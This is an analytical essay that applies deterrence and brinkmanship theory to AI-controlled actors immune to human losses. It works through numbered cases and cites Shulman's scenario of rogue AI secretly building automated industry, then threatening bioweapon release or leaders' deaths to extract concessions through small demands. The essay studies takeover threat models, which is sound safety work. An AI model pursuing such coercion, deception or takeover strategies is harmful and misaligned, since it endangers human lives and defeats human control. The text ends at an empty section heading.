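# Deterrence when AI systems do not share human physical vulnerabilities

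## How deterrence works and where it assumes that both sides can be hurt

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something by making them expect to end up worse off if they do it. Parents and police forces use it as well as armies, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists had to work out how a country could protect itself from nuclear missiles it could not stop. They concluded that a government that could not save its own cities could still deter an attack by credibly threatening to destroy the attacker's cities in retaliation.

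Suppose two nuclear states can each destroy the other's cities, and both know it. Neither attacks, because neither government wants to lose its population. Now replace one of them with an AI-controlled actor, meaning a party in which AI systems make the strategic decisions, whether they act on their own or run the forces of a state or group. This actor has missiles and wants something the human state holds, but it has no population. Although the human state can still carry out the same attack, the other side would not suffer the loss of population that made the threat work. How much of deterrence theory still applies depends on which parts of it assume that each side has a population to lose.

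### Hurting, stopping and promising

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separated two uses of military force. Force can seize, block or disarm, and then only the enemy's strength matters; used this way it "will work against weeds or floods as well as against armies". Force can also hurt. Hurting gains nothing directly and is useful only if the victim changes course to avoid it, so it needs "a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose". Schelling gave the example of a driver who bullies a way through an intersection by threatening a collision. The threat works on people who value their cars or their limbs, but it "will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

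Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm in return, so it depends on the power to hurt. A city uses it when it threatens to bomb an invader's capital. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed or hard to attempt, as thick city walls do. Writers on strategy had long kept deterrence and defence apart, and *Deterrence and Defense*, by the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961), set out to join them in one theory, with criteria for balancing them. The two overlap in denial, since walls that would hold off an attack may also persuade the attacker not to try.

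A threat has to be credible, meaning the opponent must believe that the threatener could and would carry it out. This is a particular difficulty for threats of punishment, because retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack. Schelling remarked that a hundred million Soviet deaths would be useless in stopping a Soviet attack. Robert McNamara (1967), then American defence secretary, therefore argued in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that the United States needed forces that could retaliate and that an aggressor had to be convinced it had the will to use them.

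Every threat also contains a promise not to do the harm if the other side complies. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling thought this promise was easier to convey in deterrence than in compellence, his term for using a threat to make someone act. While the other side stays put and nobody shoots, each day adds evidence that the promise will be kept. Someone told to move back a mile has no such evidence that a demand for a second mile won't follow.

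### Striking first and striking back

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the means of retaliating would survive it. McNamara used "first strike" to mean an attack that eliminates the victim's retaliatory forces, not just any attack that comes first. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) made this ability the test of a stable balance. Two gunfighters in a Western can each kill the other, but the faster one lives, so each has a reason to draw early and knows that the other does too. If both were sure of living long enough to fire back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early.

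A party makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike, as when a gunfighter draws early. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial chance of war. A party makes a preventive attack, which Military Strategy Magazine calls "the choice to strike a rival as it grows stronger", because it expects the rival to be stronger later. The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies theories of war to conflict between AI systems and people.

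Second-strike capability depends partly on how many missiles each side has. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 surviving missiles for an adequate reply, and an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the state's missiles. If the state has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A disarming strike gets harder as both arsenals grow, and Schelling concluded that fewer weapons do not always mean more safety.

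Mutual assured destruction exists when both sides have a secure second strike. McNamara defined assured destruction as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after a surprise attack. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence in the 1960s would be "the product of sustained intelligent effort" and would not follow automatically from owning nuclear weapons.

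### The inequality

A single inequality can hold these ideas together. A party that compares attacking with doing nothing will hold back when

sG < k + qL

where s is the attack's chance of success, G the gain from success, k the cost of mounting the attack, q the chance of retaliation and L the loss that retaliation inflicts. The left side is the average gain from attacking and the right side is the average cost. All five quantities are the attacker's own estimates. That is where credibility enters, since q stands for what the attacker believes about the defender, and it also means that L includes only what the attacker minds losing. Denial lowers s or raises k. Punishment works through q and L.

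Suppose a human state is considering an attack that would gain it 100 units if it succeeded. It puts its chance of success at 0.6, so sG is 60. It would lose 10 units by mounting the attack and another 500 if the defender retaliated, which it thinks is 90% likely. The right side is then 10 + 450, or 460, so the state does not attack. It would be deterred even if it thought the defender was probably bluffing, because any q above 0.1 makes the right side greater than 60. A very large L can therefore make up for a great deal of doubt about whether a government would carry out a pointless act of revenge.

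The same comparison also covers assurance. If the state believes it will suffer the same loss with probability r even when it holds back, only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so q − r replaces q. If r is 0.85, the right side drops to 10 + 0.05 × 500, or 35, and a state that could lose everything now prefers to attack.

If L is zero and the other figures keep their original values, the right side falls from 460 to 10, and attacking is worth 50 units more than restraint. Making retaliation certain changes nothing, because q multiplies zero. The condition is now sG < k, and the defender can meet it only by cutting the chance of success below 0.1, raising the cost of the attack above 60, or combining smaller changes to both, such as 0.3 and 35. If the cost stays at 10, the defence must fail less than one time in ten, whereas a defence that failed six times in ten was enough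 to deter the human state.

An L of zero is a limiting case, because a real AI-controlled actor has hardware, a power supply and unfinished aims to lose. L will vary with the weapon and the actor. But the threat fails to deter well before L reaches zero. In this example, with retaliation 90% likely, the attack is still worthwhile if L is 55 or less. The inequality also simplifies by treating war as one decision and assuming that doing nothing has no downside. A party that expects to grow weaker would dispute the second assumption.

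### Arguments that need a large L on both sides

Mutual assured destruction is the clearest case. If L is zero only for the AI-controlled actor, the human state has as much reason for restraint as before, because its own cities are still at risk, but the AI-controlled actor no longer has that reason. Deterrence by punishment then works only against the human state. Protecting the retaliatory force with silos and submarines, the usual remedy for an unstable balance, raises q but adds nothing to the right side of the inequality unless the missiles can reach something the actor values.

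The same problem affects the idea of cities as hostages. Schelling described the balance of terror as a modern version of the old custom of exchanging hostages to guarantee a bargain between parties who distrusted each other. Missiles let each side hold the other's families hostage without taking them from their homes. Goldstein observes that in a war between AI systems and people there may be no AI civilians or AI cities. In that case, only the AI systems would hold hostages.

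Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people "profoundly defensive". Such a weapon cannot destroy the other side's missiles, so it gives its owner no incentive to strike first. This reasoning holds as long as the owner fears retaliation from those missiles. An actor with nothing to lose from retaliation does not need to destroy the missiles, so it may be able to attack effectively with a weapon that kills only people.

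Winston Churchill made an argument for deterrence by retaliation in kind in 1934. In a House of Commons speech that Schelling quotes, he said that if two powers could do each other equal damage "by some particular process of war", with no advantage to either, probably neither would use it. He admitted that he could not prove this in theory. The argument depends on the damage being equal. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may not harm AI systems. If so, retaliation in kind would do no damage to AI systems that used them first.

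Denial does not require that both sides can be hurt. An interceptor that would stop a missile launched by a government would also stop the same missile launched by an AI system, whatever either of them values. But Cold War planners relied on punishment because they thought denial was unlikely to work against nuclear attack. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara contrasted assured destruction with "damage limiting", the ability to reduce the harm an enemy can do. He rejected the most ambitious version of damage limiting, which aimed to keep American deaths very low even in the heaviest possible Soviet attack, as very expensive and probably infeasible. Under the programme already approved, he estimated that a combined attack on military and urban targets in 1971 would kill 30 to 45% of Americans. Schelling reasoned similarly about air defence.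 He found an even chance of saving Chicago discouraging, but thought that a defence guaranteeing the survival of much of the striking force might be all that deterrence required. That advice made sense because the striking force could hurt someone. These judgements concerned bombers and ballistic missiles, though, and denial may be easier against other kinds of attack.

Many people have thought that some human opponents, such as terrorists, can't be deterred by punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva (2024), in *Deterring Terrorism*, list among the usual reasons that terrorists are willing to die and that they "lack a return address". In the terms used here, an attacker who is willing to die has a small L, and one without an address has a small q. An AI-controlled actor could have either problem or both, and the remedies differ. Better attribution can raise q, but it doesn't help a defender who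 knows who the attacker is and has no way to hurt them.

### Which AI systems a threat could reach

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones could overpower people without needing strategy. The systems he considers could be a single agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a union, corporation or government of different AI systems. He does not think they would need their own state, since loosely coordinated systems inside an existing country could fight something like a guerrilla war.

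An AI system that runs a human state's forces belongs in the same category, but its L is harder to determine. If the government has given the system goals that treat citizens' deaths as losses, the old threat against cities can still deter it. If its only goal is victory, citizens' deaths affect its decisions only through lost labour and broken supply lines. Schelling's account of the bombing of London in 1940 provides a human parallel. The bombs were pure violence to Londoners, but they were a cause of inefficiency to Churchill's government, which a few casualties were not going to coerce.

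Some AI systems cannot be deterred at all. A threat can deter only a party that has goals and plans around what it expects others to do. An automatic launch system that fires on a faulty sensor reading has neither goals nor expectations in the relevant sense, so the only defenses are to disconnect it or block what it launches. In Schelling's example of drivers at an intersection, one driver has to rely on the other to value the car, see the danger and control the wheel. A swarm of AI agents might meet the first two conditions but fail the third if most of its members understood a threat and none of them could restrain the rest.

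## Immunity, indifference and independence

How much an AI-controlled actor would lose from an attack depends on the weapon, what the actor wants and what it needs to keep running. People often combine these factors when they say that AI systems have nothing to fear from a pandemic. They could mean that a biological virus does not damage computers, that an AI system would not mind if people died, or that it could keep running without them. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

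Immunity means that a given weapon does not physically damage what the actor runs on. It is specific to that weapon, since a data centre that a pandemic leaves untouched can still burn down. Indifference means that the actor's goals give no weight to human deaths or a ruined environment as such, though it may still want to prevent deaths that would cut off its electricity. Independence is how far the actor can keep running and pursue its goals without human labour, power and supply chains. It grows as companies automate factories and build robots. The bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) also has separate terms for an AI's care for people and its independence.

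These losses can enter the inequality sG < k + qL in two places. Losses from human retaliation are part of L. If the actor's own weapon kills people it relies on, that loss is part of k, what the actor loses by mounting the attack. It doesn't depend on anyone making a threat or on q, the chance of retaliation, so dependence on people can restrain even an actor that believes every threat against it is a bluff.

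### Mixed cases

AI systems are physically immune to pandemics, but the threat of one, like the old threat against cities, could still deter a system whose goals count deaths among its own country's citizens as losses. Designers who gave a system those goals would make it safer for their own citizens but also easier to coerce. The system might also value only those citizens. It would then have reason to avoid releasing a disease that spreads everywhere, but no such reason to avoid using a weapon whose effects stay inside the enemy's territory.

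Suppose the system gives no weight to human life but needs technicians to replace failed pumps and cables. A pandemic that killed the technicians would stop it, so it has a practical reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers who feed them and the crews who run the power stations. It has no such reason to protect anyone else. If it needed 50 million workers scattered across every continent, it would struggle to protect them all from an uncontrolled pandemic. But if it needed only 5,000 at a handful of sites, it might be able to shelter them, and its dependence on them would protect no one else.

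A system with immunity and independence that values human life could outlast humanity, and only its goals restrain it from trying. That restraint depends on whether its developers got those goals right and whether the goals stay the same. If the system were instead indifferent to human life, it would lose nothing in a pandemic beyond the effort of causing it. Immunity, independence and indifference together form the only combination in which a threat to human lives cannot deter the system at all.

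A weapon that damages hardware, such as a nuclear missile aimed at data centres, would harm even an actor that was indifferent to human deaths. If its economy were fully automated, the loss of people would not hurt it, but the loss of power stations and factories would. If it relied on human labour, it would lose both its machines and the people who could repair them. An actor that valued its citizens would be in much the same position as a human government, whether or not it could manage without them.

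### What each hazard damages

The table separates the direct effects of six hazards on people and hardware from their effects on the supply chain that keeps the hardware working.

| Hazard | People | Hardware | Supply chain behind the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Illness and death, possibly worldwide | No direct damage | Power stations, chip factories, mines and transport lose workers |
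| Chemical attack | Death and injury, mostly in and near the target area | Usually little damage, though contamination can keep staff out | Local loss of workers and sites, unless attacks hit many places |
| Environmental collapse | Hunger, heat, disease and displacement over years | Heat and water shortages strain cooling; floods and storms can wreck sites | Grids fail more often, and mining and transport become harder |
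| Nuclear blast and electromagnetic pulse | Mass death from blast, fire and fallout; a pulse alone harms people mainly by stopping services | Blast destroys nearby sites; a pulse can disable unprotected electronics over a wide area | Grids, factories, ports and skilled staff can all go at once |
| Loss of power | Hospitals, water supply and heating fail | Machines stop when backup power runs out, but most survive | Chip factories halt and lose work in progress |
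| Loss of chip supply | Little direct harm | Existing machines run until they wear out | No replacements and no growth |

Every hazard in the table does some damage in the last column. This includes a pandemic, which does no direct damage to hardware and is where the idea of an invulnerable AI system comes from. The hazards take effect at different speeds. A data centre without electricity stops once its backup supply runs out, while one without new chips may run for years. After a pandemic, machinery would keep running unattended until something broke that only a person could fix.

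In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described what it would take to get past that point. She called the threshold a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. If the hardware resembled today's, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Such a population would be immune to disease and would not need people, but Cotra thought it might still have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry. It might also need protection against geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can bring down power grids.

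### Why mutual destruction might deter rogue AI less

Threatening to wreck a data centre deters only an actor that minds losing it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI systems acting against human control might not mind very much, and that mutual assured destruction "may have much less deterrent value on rogue AI".

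Shulman's argument begins with training, in which developers constantly create and destroy instances, or running copies, of an AI system. Goals that survive this process, and that let a system play along with training and deployment, probably do not put much weight on any one instance's survival. A group of AI systems trying to take over could therefore achieve its aims if some copies and the means to rebuild industry survived a war. A few remote facilities might hold enough equipment to make the tools that make further tools, and so regrow an industrial economy. Shulman called such equipment a seed. He concluded that once the AI systems had seeds, nothing would stop them from using mass-casualty weapons in a mutually destructive way, because they could lose everything else and still achieve their aims.

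Shulman claimed only that the premise about training was likely. It fits the way developers store AI systems. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in files, and shutting down one copy leaves those files intact. But an actor that does not mind losing an instance may mind a great deal about losing every copy, because most goals are less likely to be achieved if nothing is left to pursue them. The premise therefore weakens a threat to destroy one data centre, but not a threat to destroy all of them.

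The claim that some copies would be enough also needs qualifying. Storage is cheap, as Shulman pointed out, but a copy on a disk in a bunker cannot do anything until a computer runs it. In his example, a model with 80 terabytes of weights would need 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 500 chips with 160 gigabytes each, just to hold the weights. Developers can fit many abilities into smaller models, so the number of chips needed may fall. Copies may also fail together if they depend on the same power grid. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems of the same lineage may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, so a single failure can hit many of them at once.

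As a further complication, Shulman himself noted that a lion fighting a rival to the death removes only one of many competitors, and that both fighters may end up worse off than the lions that stayed out. If several AI factions were competing for power, one that started a mutually destructive war might preserve its copies and still lose to a faction that had kept its factories.

The argument depends mostly on the seed, which Shulman called "a very extreme technological demand". It would have to produce more parts than it lost to decay. He said the equipment would be very large with current technology, and that the AI systems would otherwise have to develop more advanced technology first. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call the underlying problem closure. A system can fully replicate itself unaided only if its output matches or exceeds its own components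 and inputs. A factory that makes 99% of its parts but not its computer chips fails this test. The idea of a seed is much older than current AI. Freitas (1981) presented a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon that would grow from a seed of 100 tons, but nobody has built one.

Chipmaking may be the hardest part for AI systems to do without humans. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He argued that the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know about particular machines exists only in their heads. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI systems on that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, or that more capable AI systems could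 relearn it by reading and experimenting. The first reply holds only if the automation comes before the war, and the second only if there is still a factory to experiment in, which there might not be after a nuclear war.

The independence an AI-controlled actor needs therefore depends on the weapon. To survive a pandemic that killed everyone, it would need robots to run the existing mines, power stations and chip factories, whereas to survive a nuclear war it would need to replace those facilities. It could reach Cotra's threshold years before it had a seed, in which case Shulman's argument would apply to biological weapons well before it applied to nuclear ones.

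Even with a seed, the actor would have something to lose. Patel compared the seed to a queen ant, which worker ants will readily die to protect. A credible threat to the queen could deter such a colony even if a threat to the workers did not. Shulman's conclusion also assumes indifference, which is a natural assumption about rogue AI. An AI system that valued human life would have a reason to avoid mutual destruction however many seeds it had.

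Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to examine the effect of independence. Occasional shocks hit AI lineages, which recover with human help, by their own means, or both. If they depend entirely on human help, the human population cannot die out under the model's assumptions. As people become fewer, they repair less, so each shock reduces the AI population more and the AI population does less harm to people. That protection disappears once AI systems can restore themselves well enough to outgrow humanity without help. In 1,000 simulated sequences of shocks with one set of parameters that met this condition, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of cases.

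The AI systems in this model do not plan and have no weapons, and the harm builds up gradually, which gives the feedback time to work. A deliberately released pandemic, by contrast, could kill most of the repair workers before the AI systems that relied on them began to fail, and both sides would lose. Dependence prevents such an attack only if the attacker understands how much it depends on people. An AI system that overestimated its independence could make a mistake that was fatal to everyone, including itself.

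### What AI still needs from people

In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining the AI systems of 2026 takes tens of millions of people. She said she did not know the true number and wanted someone to map the whole production chain to find out how many people could disappear without affecting those systems.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links between about 9,700 organisations, from chip manufacturers to the companies that deploy AI. They warn that where a few organisations control the flow of something essential, a local shock can spread through the whole system. Their map is partial because it records organisations rather than workers and is densest around the large model developers, so it is of little help in estimating how many miners or electricians the system could lose. Cotra called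 the Taiwanese company TSMC the bottleneck in making AI chips, and Lee added that thousands of people in Taiwan handle very specific tasks in chip factories.

Electricity and maintenance also depend on people. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an Uptime Institute survey of more than 800 data centre owners and operators. More than half had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs, and power problems were still the leading cause of significant outages. Operators trusted AI most with lower-risk work, such as analysing sensor data and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. The hiring figures show that operators want more staff, but not how long a data centre would keep running without any.

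Robots cannot yet fill the gap. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months, but most of them could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing. They also calculate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 human workers. Existing production of precision gears would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, although Denain and Rivière expect that limit to rise.

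*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the strongest case that machines could eventually manage without humans. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculated that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year. This assumes AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Even if such AI arrived immediately, he expects total output would take several years to double, because today's economy has few autonomous robots.

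Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, so the remaining tasks would not hold back growth for long. But an economy that needs people for 5% of its tasks may still stop if it loses the workers it already has. Cotra makes this point in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, using the term "adequacy" for the first moment at which machines could produce anything at all in a given sector without human labour. No major sector had reached adequacy, so removing the people from any of them would stop all output.

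An actor that knows this has a reason to wait. When Patel asked whether global supply chains would make AI systems easy to disrupt, Shulman agreed that large server farms were identifiable and vulnerable, and called this a relative weakness early on. He therefore expected a takeover to begin in secret if possible, with people unknowingly building the automated industry that the AI systems would later need. If the attempt came into the open sooner, the AI systems would need another way to protect the server farms, such as threatening to release a biological weapon if anyone attacked them.

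### When that need could end

Cotra thought in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10 or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use because the AI controlling them is not good enough, which could change quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Robot hands are less sensitive than human ones, and a machine that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor has worn out will not pay for itself. He pointed to Starship's delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them six years earlier and seemed about to spread everywhere, but still hadn't. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and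 hire a person for the rest, which would keep people essential for a long time.

The production estimates fit Cotra's ten-year figure better than her five-year one. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Lee imagines that replacing human workers would take 100 million robots or more. Making 100 million at 10 million a year would take a decade. It could take less time if output kept growing or if robots helped to build other robots, a possibility Denain and Rivière leave out of their projections. Cotra also considers it possible that highly capable AI systems could invent small self-replicating machines modelled on living things, and so need few humanoids.

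The number of people an AI system needs could fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra asked whether AI systems might soon manage with 1,000 unskilled workers who wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots replaced everyone, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, cables and forests around the world need workers on site. The number matters for deterrence because an actor that needs tens of millions of people cannot risk an uncontrolled pandemic. If it needs only thousands or hundreds, Cotra warned, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough.

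Immunity to a pandemic is thus worth far less to an actor that still needs people than to one that doesn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an indifferent actor has a 0.6 chance of gaining 100 units from a pandemic attack, and that mounting the attack would use up 10 units. If the deaths would also lose it 400 units of labour, k is 410, far above the average gain of 60, and the actor holds back even if nobody would retaliate. Automation would have to cut the labour loss to less than 50 units, an eighth of the original, before the attack became worthwhile.

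Full independence would remove that loss, but the actor would still depend on data centres and power stations. If it expected survivors to strike back at them with a probability of 0.9 and inflict a loss of 60, the right side of the inequality would be 10 + 54 = 64, and it would still hold back. If it expected the pandemic to leave so few people able to respond that the probability fell to 0.5, the right side would be 10 + 30 = 40, and it would attack.

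## Threats in a crisis when one side has less to lose

An AI-controlled actor could gain from a mass-casualty weapon without using it, by threatening an attack unless a government met its demands. The government would then have to decide how much risk to run before giving in. Cold War strategists analysed such contests between nuclear states that both feared catastrophe. By the same logic, an actor that fears it less has an advantage, though how much of one depends on what the actor demands and whether anyone trusts its promises.

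### Threats that leave something to chance

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept the result or punish. If punishing would hurt the threatener too, the victim may doubt that it will happen. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome that doubt: the threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, put up something they will forfeit if they back down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational.

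Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still take a step that could lead to one through accident, misjudgement or loss of control. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In brinkmanship, the two sides compete by taking such steps until one gives way.

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's example of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, arguing about what to do next. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where the footing is worse, and keep going until the other gives in. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) applied a model of brinkmanship to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. From their numbers, the United States and the Soviet Union appear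 to have come very close to nuclear war.

Leaving the outcome partly to chance can greatly increase what a threatener can extract. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) compares a blackmailer who can only start an all-out war with one who can take a visible step that might start a war. If war would hurt both sides, the first blackmailer gets nothing, because the victim knows that carrying out the threat would be foolish. But the second may be able to extract a steady stream of payments. One example in the paper is the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat who threatened to reveal Louis XV's secret plans to invade Britain. The revelation would have ruined d'Eon too, and the French crown was reluctant to pay. Then d'Eon published a few hints about the secret letters, and the crown granted an allowance and permission to stay in England.

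Now suppose that one of the roped climbers would survive the fall with a few bruises. That climber can just threaten to jump. An AI-controlled actor would be in a similar position if its own weapon could not harm it and it neither cared about the deaths nor depended on human labour. It would not need Ellsberg's four techniques or Schelling's element of chance to make the threat credible, because carrying it out would do the actor so little harm.

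### How much risk each side will accept

Suppose that a party to a crisis can stand firm or give way. Let W be the value to it of winning, S the value of giving way, and D the value of the disaster that may follow if neither side gives way. If it stands firm, it faces disaster with probability r and wins with probability 1 − r. Standing firm is the better choice when

(1 − r)W + rD > S

which can be rearranged as

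r < (W − S)/(W − D)

A party's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to giving way. The idea goes back to Ellsberg's work on threats. Critical risk rises when giving way becomes more painful and falls when the disaster becomes worse.

Suppose W = 1 and S = 0 for everyone, so that only D, the value of the disaster, differs. If D is −9 for a human government, its critical risk is 1/10, or 10%. For an independent AI-controlled actor, the same disaster might be a minor setback, with a D of −0.25 and a critical risk of 1/1.25, or 80%. If the actor still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories, D might be −4 and its critical risk 1/5, or 20%.

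The independent actor has a large advantage in this example. If it takes a step that creates a 15% chance of disaster, the government will prefer to give way, and the actor could still raise the risk much further. The actor that needs people could also win by creating a 15% risk, but it has little room for error, because a step that turned out to carry a 25% risk would be a mistake for both it and the government.

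Schwarz and Sonin's condition for a believable threat gives the same figures. The blackmailer must prefer risking war to losing the payments for good. If the payments are worth 1 and the blackmailer would lose 0.25 in a war, it will take a step with up to an 80% chance of starting one. If it would lose 9, the limit is 10%.

Critical risk applies only to future danger, because a party cannot undo risks it has already survived. A government might accept a 3% risk because it expects the other side to back down, then accept another 3% for the same reason. After ten such rounds, it would have run a total risk of about 26%, although it would not have accepted more than 10% at the start.

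Strategists use "resolve" to mean the willingness to run risks. Schram and Kenkel write in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* that more resolved actors in brinkmanship models generally take greater risks and do better. They suspect that pure brinkmanship oversimplifies nuclear crises, because states have limited ways of applying pressure that affect the political outcome as well as the risk of escalation.

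*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, by the political scientist Robert Powell, gave the concepts of resolve and critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a crisis as a sequence of moves made with incomplete information. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) then made each state uncertain of the other's resolve and found that the state with more resolve might not prevail. Greater resolve could even make a state less likely to prevail. States have to act on what they believe about each other, so a less resolved state can sometimes win by bluffing.

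Humans would find it hard to estimate D for an AI-controlled actor. They might not know how many workers it needed, and it would have a reason to exaggerate its independence. An actor with a critical risk of 20%, for example, would benefit if people thought the figure was 80%. But if people had learned to expect such bluffs, they might not believe an actor that really was independent. A government could then stand firm because it wrongly expected the actor to back down long before the danger became serious, and realize its mistake too late.

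### A population held hostage

In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman described a scenario in which AI systems are acting against human control, but governments can still destroy the server farms they run on. The AI systems demonstrate that they could kill most people in the world with biological weapons. A government would then have to decide whether destroying the servers was worth losing most of its citizens. Shulman compared the AI systems' position to that of a nuclear superpower, and said that negotiating with a power that can destroy your country is different from dealing with a criminal. He didn't think this threat alone would let the AI systems take over everything, but he thought it could hold off many countermeasures.

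Patel objected that the AI systems were obviously aiming at a takeover, and that governments would rather let most of their people die than lose power completely. In the formula, a larger demand raises the critical risk because it makes giving way worse. The human critical risk was 10% when giving way was worth 0. If giving way means losing power for good, its value S might be −8, and the critical risk rises to (1 + 8)/(1 + 9), or 90%. Taken literally, Patel's objection treats giving way as worse than the disaster. If S were −10, the formula would give 110%, meaning that the government would stand firm even if disaster was certain.

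The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) discusses a similar problem between states in *The Art of Coercion*. Demands for regime change leave the target almost no room to bargain, and Pauly remarks that "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death."

The independent actor would not necessarily back down, even though 90% is higher than its 80%. Control of the world would presumably be worth more to it than the prize in the original example. If winning were worth 9 to it instead of 1, its critical risk would be 9/9.25, or about 97%. Both sides would then be willing to run a very high risk, and the crisis could easily end in disaster.

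Shulman replied that the government would be choosing between certain death now and giving way, with a chance that it could catch up later or that the promises it accepted would turn out to be true. If so, it might value giving way at considerably more than −8. He also suggested that AI systems could threaten individual leaders with death that same day. A leader threatened this way might care less about who ruled the country afterwards.

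Patel's reasoning also applies to the AI systems. The actor that needed people had a critical risk of only 20% because giving way was worth 0 to it. If a government would destroy all the actor's servers once it gave way, S might be −3, and the actor's critical risk would rise to (1 + 3)/(1 + 4), or 80%. A government that demanded the actor's complete destruction would therefore lose the advantage it had gained from the actor's dependence on people.

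### Small demands

The AI systems in Shulman's scenario first ask governments only not to interfere while they build robots and factories that could survive without humanity. Strategists call gaining a large concession through a series of small ones "salami tactics." *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes Schelling's account of how the superpowers wore away each other's spheres of influence. One of them could begin an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and enlarge it gradually, so that no single step triggered the response the other had committed itself to making.

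Suppose the AI-controlled actor splits its demand for total control into nine smaller ones, each of which costs the government 1 unit. The first would take the government from 1 to 0, and its critical risk is the original 10%. If it concedes, the second demand would take it from 0 to −1, and its critical risk is 1/9, or 11%. The government's critical risk keeps rising because it has less to lose in a disaster after each concession, but it is still only 50% at the ninth demand. If each concession is worth 1 unit to the actor, the actor's critical risk is 80% every time, so it can win all nine contests. The government ends up at −8, an outcome it would have run a 90% risk of disaster to avoid if the actor had demanded everything at once.

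This works only if the government doesn't look ahead. If the government resisted every demand until the actor had run the full critical risk, the chance of getting through all nine contests without disaster would be 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × … × 1/2, or 1/10. The actor would face a 90% chance of disaster whether it made one large demand or nine small ones. Small demands help the actor when the government gives way early because no single concession seems worth a catastrophe. A government that knew the other eight demands were coming would treat the first as a demand for total control.

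Some concessions also change the next contest. If a government lets an actor automate its supply chain without interfering, the actor's critical risk could rise from 20% to 80%. Not interfering may seem harmless at the time, but the government will have given up the dependence that restrained the actor. Schwarz and Sonin found that when concessions strengthen an aggressor, a risk-averse victim may prefer to fight early, which is one motive for preventive attack.

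### How language models behave in simulated crises

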